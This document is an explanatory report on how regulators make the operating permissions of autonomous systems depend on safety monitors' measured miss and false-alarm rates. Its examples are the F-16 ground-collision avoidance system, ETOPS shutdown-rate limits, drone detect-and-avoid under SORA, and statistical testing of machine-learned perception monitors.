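# How operating permissions for autonomous systems depend on the measured error rates of their safety monitors

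## What a safety monitor does and how its errors are counted

A safety monitor is a device, program or person that watches an automated system and triggers a protective action when it detects danger. Some military jets carry one that pulls the airplane out of a dive before it hits the ground. Trading firms run programs that stop an oversized order before it reaches the exchange, and companies testing automated cars may put a person behind the wheel who can brake. Regulators in all three industries decide where and when such a system may operate, how fast, how low, with how much capital, and with or without human supervision. Together these permissions make up the system's operating latitude. A monitor that rarely fails to act can justify more latitude, so the system's permissions depend partly on how people count the monitor's failures.

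### Monitor, switch and fallback

A system with a safety monitor has four parts. An automated function performs the task. A monitor measures a quantity, such as altitude, distance or the size of an order, and compares it with a threshold. When the measurement crosses the threshold, a switch transfers control from the automated function to a fallback, which is either a safe action (stop, climb, cancel the order) or a simpler controller that engineers can check more thoroughly.

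*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes this design for aircraft, cars and robots. Its main example is an F-16 flight over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted three times over the radio for him to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Here a human pilot filled the role of the automated function, but the design is the same for both because the monitor tracks where the aircraft is heading.

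A monitor's threshold has to be set so that it triggers while the fallback can still work, well before the limit itself. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time. The distance the car needs to stop is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the braking deceleration. At 100 miles per hour, with half a second to react and hard braking of 8 meters per second squared, the car needs almost 150 meters. If the monitor correctly recognizes the wall but only at 100 meters, the car cannot stop in time, so the detection counts as a miss for safety purposes.

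### Four outcomes and one threshold

At any moment there either is a danger that calls for action or there is not, and the monitor either triggers or stays silent.

| | Danger | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor triggers | Correct intervention | False alarm |
| Monitor stays silent, or triggers too late | Miss | Correct silence |

Each occasion in the "danger" column is a demand, an occasion when the monitor should act. The miss rate is the share of demands in the lower cell. Engineers also call it the false-negative rate or the missed-detection probability.

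Moving the threshold shifts cases between the rows in both columns. If the car's monitor triggers at 250 meters instead of 150, it will catch more of the walls that its sensor detects poorly, but it will also brake for obstacles that the automated function was about to steer around. A better sensor can reduce both kinds of error, but with a given sensor a designer can reduce one only by increasing the other.

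False alarms can also cause harm. Sudden braking on a highway can cause a rear-end collision, and a trading halt can leave a firm holding positions it cannot close. False alarms can far outnumber real ones because danger is rare. If a system makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and its monitor raises a false alarm once in 100 hours, the monitor triggers about eleven times in 1,000 hours, and ten of those alarms are false. People may learn to ignore the alarms, and an operator may make the monitor less sensitive to reduce them. Because a monitor that triggers all the time never misses a dangerous error, a miss rate is close to meaningless without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

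### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Safety documents use several numbers that sound alike and answer different questions.

| Quantity | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | misses ÷ demands | How often does the monitor fail when someone needs it? |
| Dangerous events per hour | unhandled dangerous errors ÷ operating hours | How often does danger get through? |
| Diagnostic coverage | rate of detected dangerous faults ÷ rate of all dangerous faults | How much of a component's own breakdown do its checks find? |
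| Risk ratio | probability of a near collision with the avoidance system ÷ probability without it | How much risk remains once the system is on board? |

A simple multiplication links the miss rate to the hourly rate. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and its monitor misses 1 error in 100. Then

1/1,000 per hour × 1/100 = 1/100,000 per hour,

or one unhandled error in 100,000 hours on average. The same monitor on a system that errs every hour would let a dangerous error through every 100 hours, so the miss rate alone does not tell a regulator whether an operation is safe.

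The multiplication also requires that the 1 in 100 miss rate be measured on the errors that this particular system makes. Suppose testers measured it on easy cases, but one in ten of the system's real errors is of a kind that the monitor misses half the time. The true miss rate is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5.9 percent, and an unhandled error occurs about every 17,000 hours. The system and monitor are likely to fail together in this way if they share a sensor or a design assumption.

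This condition affects one of the design's main advantages. Hobbs and colleagues argue that engineers can verify the safety mechanism once and then change the primary controller without verifying the mechanism again. That holds if the mechanism provably keeps the system within safe states whatever command arrives, though they add that such a proof covers only a mathematical model, which the real machine may not match. It does not hold for a monitor whose miss rate was estimated from tests, because a software update to the controller can change the mix of errors and make the old estimate wrong even if the monitor is unchanged.

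Diagnostic coverage is the number outsiders are most likely to misunderstand. It is the share of a component's dangerous faults that its self-checks detect, weighted by how often each fault occurs. A camera with 99 percent coverage detects nearly all of its own dangerous faults, but it may still fail to pick out a pedestrian at dusk while in perfect working order. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (Brissaud and Oliveira, 2015) uses λ_D for the rate of a component's dangerous faults and λ_DD for the rate of those that continuous self-checks detect. Coverage is λ_DD/λ_D, and the rate of undetected dangerous faults is (1 − coverage) × λ_D.

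Their paper deals with safety functions that face at most one demand a year. For these, the engineering standard IEC 61508 requires calculating the average probability that random hardware faults have disabled the function when a demand comes. In one case, the dangerous fault rate is 2.7 per million hours and coverage is 50 percent, so self-checks find half of the dangerous faults. An inspection every six months finds 90 percent of the rest. A first-order calculation over the assumed eight-year period gives a probability of about 0.7 percent that the function is disabled when a demand comes. More than half of that comes from the 5 percent of dangerous faults that neither the self-checks nor the inspections can find, because each one can persist for years. The 0.7 percent is only part of the miss rate, because it excludes dangers that healthy hardware fails to recognize.

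The risk ratio is broader than a miss rate because it also includes harm that the monitor causes. In a hypothetical set of encounters between aircraft, 100 near collisions would occur if no aircraft had an avoidance system. With the system on board, 5 of the 100 still happen and avoidance maneuvers create 3 new ones, so the miss rate is 5 percent and the risk ratio is (5 + 3) / 100, or 0.08. A system with a ratio above 1 would make flying more dangerous, even if it missed few threats.

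### How rules connect a monitor to permission

A regulator can make a system's operating permissions depend on its safety monitor in three main ways. It can set a numerical limit on the monitor's error rate and grant permission to applicants who show a rate at or below it. It can require a test or a process, such as a trial, a safety case or a yearly certificate, without setting a rate. Or it can grant permission in stages, starting with a narrow approval and widening it as evidence accumulates.

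The three often occur together. A number in a rule may be a design target that a manufacturer meets by calculation, a result from simulation, or a count from actual operation, and these deserve different amounts of trust. It also matters whether a breach ends the permission or only starts an inquiry.

### Twin-engine flights far from an airport

Long flights by twin-engine airliners illustrate this with unusually clear numbers, although the error rate is that of the engines rather than a monitor. An airplane that loses one engine has to reach an airport on the other. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), an airline needs authorization for any route with a point more than 60 minutes from an adequate airport at single-engine speed.

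The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) recounts how the agency widened the diversion limit in steps, to 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. The 2007 rule made longer diversions possible. Throughout, the agency used the in-flight shutdown rate, which is the number of shutdowns over the past twelve months divided by the engine-hours in the same period. Before 1985 the FAA considered 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours the best that the industry could achieve. By 2007 the rate had fallen to 0.01 or lower, which the agency credited to design changes and aggressive maintenance aimed at keeping the rate under the limits.

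The middle column below gives the rates in the FAA's *Appendix K*, which a manufacturer must meet to get design approval based on service experience. They were still in force at the end of August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's online copy of the regulation, *Appendix K to Part 25*. The right-hand column comes from CustomsMobile's copy of the airlines' rule, *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS*.

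| Permitted diversion time | Highest world-fleet rate for design approval (shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours) | Airline's own rate above which it must review its operations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 |

For a 120-minute approval with a rate above 0.02, the manufacturer must also list corrective actions that would lower the rate to 0.02. The FAA can approve exceptions to all three limits.

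The world fleet normally needs at least 250,000 engine-hours of service before approval. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, that amounts to five shutdowns. If all those hours fell within the twelve months, an engine type with twice the permitted rate would still pass by luck about one time in fifteen. Under the "Early ETOPS" method, a manufacturer can also seek approval without the service record. The same 0.02 and 0.01 then become design objectives, and analysis, ground tests and demonstration flights replace the count of shutdowns. Under the European guidance, EASA's *Chapter I General Considerations*, one serious event may lead to immediate revocation of such an approval.

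An airline that exceeds its permitted shutdown rate has 30 days to report its investigation and any necessary corrective action. The FAA says that it will not revoke an approval solely because of a high rate, since one shutdown can put a small fleet over the limit. Ten twin-engine airplanes flying ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year, so a single shutdown gives a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours and keeps the airline above the 0.01 limit for a whole year. A fleet of 100 flying the same hours could have seven shutdowns and stay below it. But if the agency finds a common cause or a systemic problem behind a series of shutdowns, it may shorten the permitted diversion time or withdraw the approval until the airline fixes the problem.

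The definition of a shutdown was also contested, because each event matters so much. An event counts as a shutdown if a pilot briefly cycles the start control, even if the engine then runs normally. It does not count if the engine relights automatically or stays on without giving the desired thrust.

A simplified calculation shows why the limits are so tight. If each engine fails at a rate *r* per hour, the chance of losing one during a flight of *H* hours is about 2*rH*, and the chance of losing the other during a diversion of *T* hours is *rT*. The chance of losing both is therefore about 2*r*²*HT*. For a ten-hour flight, a three-hour diversion and a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, that is about one flight in 40 million. Halving the shutdown rate cuts the risk to a quarter, so the diversion could be four times as long at the original risk. European authorities wanted the required rate to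 fall gradually as diversion time rose. The FAA preferred a single limit of 0.01 per 1,000 hours for all diversions beyond 180 minutes, because it considered independent engine failures at that rate rare enough for other hazards to matter more.

All of this assumes that the failure of one engine does not make the other more likely to fail. In April 2018 that assumption proved false for some Boeing 787s with Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) explains that after one engine stops, the other normally runs at maximum continuous thrust, and that prolonged running at high thrust could make compressor blades vibrate until they broke. The agency cut the diversion limit from 330 to 140 minutes, as AINonline (2018) reported, and prohibited extended flights for some engine variants. An average shutdown rate from ordinary flying could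 not have revealed the problem, because the problem appears only after one engine has failed.

The same regulations do require monitors but don't specify how often those monitors may miss. Under Appendix K, an airplane without a flight engineer must alert the crew when fuel falls below what it needs to reach its destination, and the alert must come early enough for the crew to divert safely. To justify this requirement, the FAA cited two landings without engine power, one of them in 2001 after a crew failed to notice a fuel leak.

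## How a monitor's miss rate is measured

The F-16 recovery over Arizona in 2016 was easy to count because the monitor acted, and a video of the event became public four months later, as Hobbs and colleagues note. A miss often goes unnoticed. If the monitor does not act while a jet descends toward a ridge and the pilot happens to pull up in time, nobody may ever learn that the monitor should have acted. People usually discover a miss in service only when harm follows or when someone later reviews the records and labels the dangerous moments.

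An operator's records can make a monitor look better than it is, because they leave out misses that don't end in accidents. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 dangerous situations in a year. The monitor acts in 950 of them and misses 50, and one miss in ten ends in an accident. The records then show 950 interventions and 5 accidents, which gives an apparent miss rate of about 0.5 percent, when the true rate is 5 percent. Most miss rates are therefore measured in staged or simulated situations, where the testers know when the monitor should act.

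### Staging and simulating danger

In fault injection, engineers put a chosen set of faults into a system, such as a frozen sensor reading, a flipped bit in memory or a blurred camera image, and measure the share that the monitor detects in time. They know exactly how many faults they injected, but their selection may not reflect how often each kind occurs in service. If a monitor detects 95 of 100 kinds of fault, and the five it misses make up a third of the faults that occur in service, its miss rate is 5 percent in the test and 33 percent in service.

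An injected fault may also be harmless. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) shows camera images of a pedestrian with different disturbances added. The pedestrian detector still worked in smoke and with a grid of squares blanked out, but it failed in sun flare. A tester who counts every disturbed image as a demand on the monitor therefore counts unnecessary alarms as correct detections.

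Engineers test aircraft collision avoidance systems in simulation, because they need many thousands of near collisions and real traffic supplies very few. They use radar recordings of ordinary flights to measure how aircraft move when they pass near each other, including their speeds, climb rates and turns. They fit a statistical model to these movements and use it to generate artificial encounters. A computer runs each encounter once without the avoidance system and once with it, and counts the near collisions. The risk ratio is the number of near collisions with the system divided by the number without it, and some drone rules set limits on this ratio.

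Running each encounter twice also separates the collisions that the system prevented from those that it caused. Service records cannot separate them, because each flight happens only once. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes the same method for perception monitors, where the method shows both the failures avoided and the needless interventions.

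The result depends on the traffic model. Recordings from today's airspace contain few encounters with aircraft types that are only now entering service. The simulation also needs assumptions about sensor errors and how quickly pilots follow an instruction. If pilots respond more slowly than the model assumes, the real risk ratio will be worse, even if the avoidance software works as designed.

Even a simulation can waste most of its runs on easy cases. Suppose heavy rain accompanies one demand in 1,000, and a monitor misses 20 percent of demands in heavy rain and none otherwise. Its overall miss rate is 0.02 percent. In 10,000 ordinary runs, testers would expect ten demands in heavy rain and two misses, too few for a reliable estimate. With rare-event sampling, they simulate 1,000 demands in heavy rain, see about 200 misses, and multiply that 20 percent miss rate by the 1-in-1,000 frequency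 of heavy rain to estimate the overall rate. More general versions weight each simulated case by its probability in service divided by its probability in the test.

The weights can be wrong, however. If heavy rain actually accompanies one demand in 100, the miss rate is 0.2 percent, ten times the estimate. And if glare also causes misses but nobody simulated it, the estimate leaves those misses out.

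In track and flight tests, testers drive a real car toward a dummy or fly a real aircraft toward a simulated obstacle, and record whether the monitor triggered and whether the fallback worked in time. These tests reveal delays that a simulation may leave out. *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, by Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues, cites ARP-6539, an aviation practice for verifying monitors, under which a monitor's specification should account for needless triggers, reaction time and the time needed to confirm a fault. Waiting for confirmation reduces false alarms but delays the response, and a car at 100 miles per hour travels 13 meters in 0.3 seconds.

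Such tests are expensive, so testers run few of them, and they choose conditions in which a miss will not kill anyone. A good result with a dummy on a dry track in daylight is weak evidence that the monitor would detect a child on a wet street at night.

### Using records and inspections

Engineers can also feed old sensor recordings to a monitor and see when it would have triggered. In a variant often called shadow mode, they run the monitor alongside the live system with the monitor's output disconnected. Both methods use real conditions, including ones that no tester would have thought to stage. To calculate a miss rate, though, someone must label the dangerous moments.

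The choice of moments to label can hide misses. Suppose reviewers look only at the times when a human driver braked for a real danger. The silent monitor triggered in 180 of these 200 cases, so its miss rate appears to be 10 percent. The logs also contain 50 dangers that the drivers did not notice, and the monitor missed 25 of these. The true rate is 45 out of 250, or 18 percent. The 10 percent figure would have been right if the monitor's misses were unrelated to the drivers', but darkness and glare can affect both. Backtesting of trading-risk models avoids much of this problem because the accounts show each day's loss.

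A recording also can't show what would have happened after an intervention. If a silent monitor would have braked three seconds into a drive, everything logged after that point happened without that braking. Testers can therefore use replay to show that the monitor triggered, but they need a simulation or a physical test to find out whether triggering would have helped.

Technicians check a monitor that rarely acts with periodic proof tests, in which they apply an artificial signal, such as a false pressure reading, and see whether the protective action follows. They use the number of failed tests to estimate how often the monitor breaks down unnoticed. If it breaks down at a rate λ and technicians test it every *T* hours, a breakdown lasts *T*/2 hours on average before they find it, so the probability that the monitor is broken when it is needed is about λ*T*/2. At one breakdown per million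 hours and a yearly test, that is 0.4 percent. The formula assumes that the test finds every breakdown and that the repair works. It covers only breakdowns, so the result is a lower limit on the miss rate.

### How many demands a claim needs

Suppose a monitor handles every demand in a test. Its miss rate may still be above zero, because a monitor that occasionally fails can get through a short test by luck. If it misses a share *p* of demands, it handles *n* independent demands in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, testers can rule out any miss rate that would have produced such a clean record with a probability of 5 percent or less:

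(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. The number of demands required is therefore

*n* ≈ 3/*p*.

A claim that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands requires about 3,000 demands without a miss, and a claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000. Fifty test-track runs without a miss support only a claim that the miss rate is below 6 percent. If a demand arises once every 1,000 hours of operation, collecting 3,000 in service takes three million hours.

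A single miss raises the requirement by more than half.

| Miss rate to support at 95% confidence | Demands needed with no miss | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

If testers planned 3,000 demands and saw one miss, their best single estimate is 1 in 3,000, which is well below 1 in 1,000. But the highest rate they cannot rule out rises to about 1 in 630, so the claim fails. If they decide only after seeing the miss to run another 1,700 demands and use the second column, they give the monitor a second chance to pass, and a monitor that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 will pass nearly 8 percent of the time instead of 5. Testers can avoid this by fixing the rule for extending the test in advance. If engineers repair the flaw that caused the miss, the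 old demands count toward the repaired monitor only if the repair changed nothing else that matters.

Good monitors can also fail the test. A monitor that misses 1 demand in 10,000, a tenth of the rate the claim allows, has a 26 percent chance of missing at least one of 3,000 demands.

All these numbers require independent demands, and a large dataset may contain fewer of them than it seems. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for a camera system that finds runways. Their main test set has 2,212 images but only 79 runways. They kept each runway's images together when they divided their training data, because images of the same runway are too similar to treat as separate. If a monitor's result were the same for every image of a given runway, a perfect score on the whole set would support a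 miss rate below about 4 percent, compared with 0.14 percent if all 2,212 images were independent.

The demands must also be representative, because even 30,000 clean ones are no evidence about a condition that the test left out.

### Monitors for machine-learned perception

A camera system that learned to recognize pedestrians from examples has no written definition of a pedestrian against which a monitor could check its output. Its monitors look for indirect signs of trouble instead, such as an image unlike the training images or an obstacle that appears and vanishes between frames. To compare such monitors, Guerin and colleagues proposed three scores. In their simplest form, each is a share of all test cases:

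- Safety gain: the system was wrong and the monitor triggered.
- Residual hazard: the system was wrong and the monitor stayed silent.
- Availability cost: the system was right and the monitor triggered anyway.

The miss rate is the residual hazard divided by the sum of residual hazard and safety gain. The general form of the scores uses the safety and progress of the whole vehicle instead of "right" and "wrong", which can completely change the assessment.

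Guerin and colleagues showed this with a simulated car and a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times with twelve kinds of image disturbance at various strengths. The monitor stopped the car when image contrast fell too low or when detected objects appeared implausibly. It missed 24 percent of the detector's errors when judged image by image, and reduced availability by only 6.5 percent. When the researchers looked at what happened to the car, the monitor prevented half of the accidents but reduced availability by 80 percent. A false alarm counts as one bad image in the first calculation, but in the simulation it stopped the car for the rest of the run.

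The accident figure is uncertain because it rests on so few cases. About 15 percent of the runs, or roughly eight, involved an accident without the monitor, so "half" means about four. The data are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 16 to 84 percent.

In another of their experiments, a monitor checked emergency landing sites for a drone, using 420 aerial images. The monitor removed about 80 percent of the hazard when the researchers scored each site separately, but only a third when they scored the place where the drone would finally land. It sometimes rejected a safe site when no other was available, and the drone then had to open its parachute wherever it was. These false alarms directly reduced safety, which a miss rate would not have shown.

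A tester has to compare the share of errors a monitor catches with the share of all images it rejects, because a monitor that rejects 40 percent of images at random will also reject about 40 percent of those on which the system errs. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of three monitors on 79 datasets that contained unfamiliar objects, noise, anomalies, changed conditions and deliberately misleading images. The monitors were no more accurate than a random one.

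The runway results from 2026 look modest by this standard. Dario and colleagues used three monitors. One compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach path, another compared simple image properties such as brightness with the training images, and the third looked for unusual values inside the neural network. The runway detector was wrong on 20.2 percent of the test images. With all three monitors, undetected errors fell to 10.5 percent of all images, a miss rate of 52 percent. The monitors caught 48 percent of the errors but rejected 41 percent of all images, which is only slightly better than rejecting images at random. The internal monitor caught the most errors relative to the images it rejected, with 20 percent of the errors caught and 11 percent of the images rejected. The researchers concluded that the monitors made the system available too rarely for safety-critical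 use.

### What happens when conditions change

Dario and colleagues also added fog, blur, noise and extra brightness to the same 2,212 images. The miss rates and false-alarm rates below follow from their scores. A false alarm here means the monitor rejected an image that the detector had handled correctly.

| Condition | Detector's error rate | Image-property monitor: miss rate | Image-property monitor: false-alarm rate | Internal monitor: miss rate |
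|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 20% | 80% | 19% | 80% |
| Light fog | 24% | 63% | 41% | 79% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 4% | 94% | 73% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 85% | 22% | 84% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 0% | 100% | 94% |

On the original images, the two monitors had the same miss rate, and the internal monitor raised fewer false alarms. In heavy noise, the internal monitor missed nearly every error. The image-property monitor missed none, but only because it rejected every image. A miss rate measured on clear images would not have predicted either result. An average over all conditions would depend on how much fog and noise the testers included.

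In *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2023) tested whether a monitor that detects unfamiliar images could make automatic braking safer in rain. They recorded 100 clips of simulated city driving and added rain at ten levels, from none to 90 percent. The car braked if either the object detector found an obstacle or the monitor classified the image as unfamiliar. Their risk score counted a failure to brake for an obstacle three times as heavily as needless braking. The best design without the monitor scored 0.634, and the best with it scored 0.210, a reduction of two-thirds. Most of the remaining risk came from needless braking.

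They measured the timing on a small onboard computer that both programs had to share. A monitor that missed its deadline gave no protection, however accurate it was. They found a design that worked with a new image every 250 milliseconds, but no design fitted the hardware at 200 milliseconds, which would have allowed higher speeds.

The improvement may not carry over to other conditions, such as glare or snow, because the researchers chose the internal signal that responded best to rain and then tested the monitor in rain. They also treated errors in successive images as independent, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, since rain that hides an obstacle in one frame will probably hide it in the next. They note that the calculated risk is invalid if the mix of unusual cases in service differs from the mix in the test data.

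### Statistical bounds and their main assumption

Some recent monitors come with a mathematical limit on their miss rate, usually derived by a method called conformal prediction. Engineers collect *N* dangerous cases and calculate the monitor's danger score for each. If a new dangerous case comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the *N* + 1 places when all the scores are ranked. If the engineers set the threshold just low enough to catch all *N* old cases, the monitor misses the new one only when it has the lowest score, which happens with probability 1/(*N* + 1). If they raise the threshold so that the monitor misses the *j* lowest-scoring old cases, the probability of missing the new one is at most (*j* + 1)/(*N* + 1).

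Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, applied this to a simulated test maneuver in which the pilot pushes the rudder one way and then the other. The aircraft's handling varied from run to run, and a run became unsafe when sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. The monitor had to warn the pilot a quarter of a second before that. With 50 unsafe runs for calibration and a limit of 10 percent, the threshold is set so that the monitor misses the four lowest-scoring runs, since (4 + 1)/(50 + 1) is 9.8 percent. The researchers repeated the calibration on ten datasets and tested on 500 runs, and the measured miss rate stayed below their chosen limit. However, a quarter of a second gives a pilot very little time to react, so a warning that counts as successful might still come too late.

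Fifty dangerous cases cannot support a limit below 1/51, or about 2 percent, unless the monitor triggers all the time. A limit of 1 in 1,000 needs at least 999 dangerous cases. That is about a third of the 3,000 demands in the zero-miss calculation, but the conformal limit is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have drawn. With 999 cases, about one calibration in twenty produces a monitor that misses more than 3 demands in 1,000. A regulator who wants 95 percent confidence that one particular monitor meets the 1-in-1,000 limit still needs about 3,000 cases.

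Whether the limit covers misses or false alarms also matters. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) sets a threshold so that, with a chosen probability, the monitor detects every moment in a new run when the condition it watches for is present. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which deals with robot failures, uses a related method but calibrates it only on successful runs, so its guarantee limits false alarms but not misses.

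Every one of these guarantees assumes that the new cases resemble the calibration cases. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, put that assumption into the formula:

miss rate ≤ δ + 1/(*N* + 1) + *D*.

Here δ is the chosen risk limit, *N* is the number of calibration runs in which perception failed, and *D* is the largest difference between any event's probability in calibration and its probability in service. If one kind of failure makes up 5 percent of cases in calibration and 25 percent in service, *D* is at least 0.2, and a risk limit of 5 percent becomes at least 25 percent.

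The researchers tested the method on a simulated aircraft that used a camera to steer as it taxied down a runway. Its neural network was trained on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings, but the new conditions included rain, snow and darkness. When the monitor triggered, the aircraft braked to a stop. The researchers made 100 calibration runs and then 900 test runs in the same mix of conditions, so *D* was zero by design. The measured miss rate stayed within the limit at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero for limits as low as 5 percent. With a 10 percent limit, the aircraft never left the runway, and more than 80 percent of the runs that the monitor stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

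Outside a simulation, nobody can calculate *D* exactly, and Sinha and colleagues say they cannot bound it tightly without further assumptions. They suggest recalibrating before moving a system to a new setting. For example, an aircraft whose network was trained on American runways would make some trial runs in Europe before relying on its monitor there.

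## Drones: collision-avoidance performance and the airspace it opens

A drone that flies out of its pilot's sight needs a way to notice an approaching helicopter or light airplane. Aviation authorities call this "detect and avoid". The detector may be a radar on the ground, a receiver that picks up the positions other aircraft broadcast, or a person following traffic on a screen. The fallback is usually a quick descent or a turn. How well the system must work depends on how much traffic the drone is likely to meet.

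European and British authorities judge that with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS) developed SORA. JARUS is a group of aviation regulators whose guidelines have no legal force until a country or the European Union adopts them. SORA applies to flights that are too risky for the simplest drone rules but don't need the full certification of a passenger aircraft.

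### From air risk class to required performance

SORA sorts airspace into four air risk classes, ranging from ARC-a, where a drone will almost never meet a crewed aircraft, to ARC-d, where it may meet them often. An operator can lower the class before takeoff by restricting where and when the drone flies. The resulting class determines how well the detect-and-avoid system must perform.

The numbers are in Annex D of the guidelines, which JARUS (2019) based on several earlier studies.

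| Remaining air risk class | Required level | Highest risk ratio | Expected share of aircraft detected | Permitted loss of the function | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-a | None | None | None | Under 1 per 100 flight hours | None |
| ARC-b | Low | 0.66 | About 50% | Under 1 per 100 flight hours | Operator declares |
| ARC-c | Medium | 0.33 | About 90% | Under 1 per 1,000 flight hours | Operator supplies evidence |
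| ARC-d | High | 0.1 | Left to industry standards | Under 1 per 100,000 flight hours | Third party verifies |

Even in ARC-a, the authority may ask for some protection. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) mentions parts of northern Sweden where there are so few crewed aircraft that a drone could meet the safety target without a detect-and-avoid system.

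A limit of 0.66 is weak because it requires the system to prevent only about a third of near collisions. Even the strictest limit requires only a tenfold reduction in risk, so most of the safety has to come from the choice of airspace. EASA's target is fewer than one mid-air collision per 10 million flight hours where pilots mainly keep themselves apart, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic control separates them. If collisions fall in proportion to near collisions, a system that just meets the 0.33 limit achieves the first target only in airspace where a drone without the system would collide less than once per 3.3 million flight hours.

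Applicants don't have to make this calculation. The air risk class is a qualitative judgment about how often aircraft meet, and nobody has to measure the rate for the specific flight. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA)'s *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* tells readers to assume that an application using the method meets the JARUS target. It adds that the CAA is working with JARUS on newer accident data and on validating the assumptions behind the target.

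The air risk class also affects requirements unrelated to collision avoidance. It combines with a score for the danger to people on the ground to give an overall level from I to VI, which determines how closely the authority examines the drone's design, maintenance and crew training. For a drone with a ground risk score of 3, the overall level is II in ARC-b, IV in ARC-c and VI in ARC-d. Under the European text, a drone at level IV needs EASA to have verified important parts of its design, and a drone at level VI needs a type certificate, as a crewed aircraft does.

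A better detector does not lower this overall level, because the remaining air risk class depends on measures the operator planned before the flight. An operator who moves a route from ARC-c to ARC-b has an easier risk ratio to meet and often faces a lighter examination of everything else. Using a detector that far exceeds the medium requirement provides neither benefit.

### Detecting an aircraft in time

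The 50 and 90 percent shares refer to aircraft inside a "detection volume", the airspace in which the operator must detect other aircraft to be able to avoid them. Its size depends on how fast the other aircraft may approach and how long the drone takes to get out of the way, not on the sensor's range.

This volume can be large because of the delays that JARUS allows at the low level. For traffic 3 nautical miles away, JARUS accepts position data that are 10 seconds old and refresh every 5 seconds. The pilot's command may take 5 seconds to reach the drone, which should then be able to descend to a safe height, such as the level of the nearest trees or 60 feet, in less than a minute. If the pilot needs 5 seconds to decide, the total delay can reach 85 seconds.

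An airplane at 120 knots covers 3 nautical miles in 90 seconds, so a hovering drone would get out of its way with 5 seconds to spare. At 150 knots the airplane arrives after 72 seconds, before the drone can get clear, so the detection counts as a miss even if the receiver worked perfectly.

The medium level is stricter. The pilot has to be able to decide within 5 seconds of the warning, and the command may take at most 3 seconds. JARUS suggests fresh position data at least every 3 seconds. It also suggests that the drone should be able to fly at 50 knots, climb or descend at 500 feet per minute and turn at 3 degrees per second. At these modest rates, a drone needs about 40 seconds to descend from 400 feet to 60 and 30 seconds to make a right-angle turn.

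The rule sets a separate limit on how often the function may be lost, because the detection shares apply only while the equipment works. Suppose a medium-level system breaks down once in 1,000 flight hours and the drone flies on for half an hour each time. The system is then out of action for 0.05 percent of the flying time, but it may miss 10 percent of aircraft while working, so nearly all the misses the rule tolerates occur when the equipment is working.

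### A worked example

Suppose that 100 near collisions would occur without a detect-and-avoid system. If the system detects half of the aircraft involved and the drone successfully avoids 90 percent of those, it prevents 45 near collisions and 55 remain. The risk ratio is 0.55, which is good enough for the low level. For now this leaves out any new near collisions that the avoidance maneuvers cause. In general,

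risk ratio = 1 − (share detected × share of those avoided).

| Share detected | Share of those avoided | Risk ratio | Strictest level met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.55 | Low |
| 90% | 90% | 0.19 | Medium |
| 90% | 100% | 0.10 | High, with no margin |
| 95% | 95% | 0.098 | High |

A system that detects 90 percent of aircraft meets the high level only if it avoids every aircraft it detects, because a better maneuver can't make up for the aircraft it doesn't detect.

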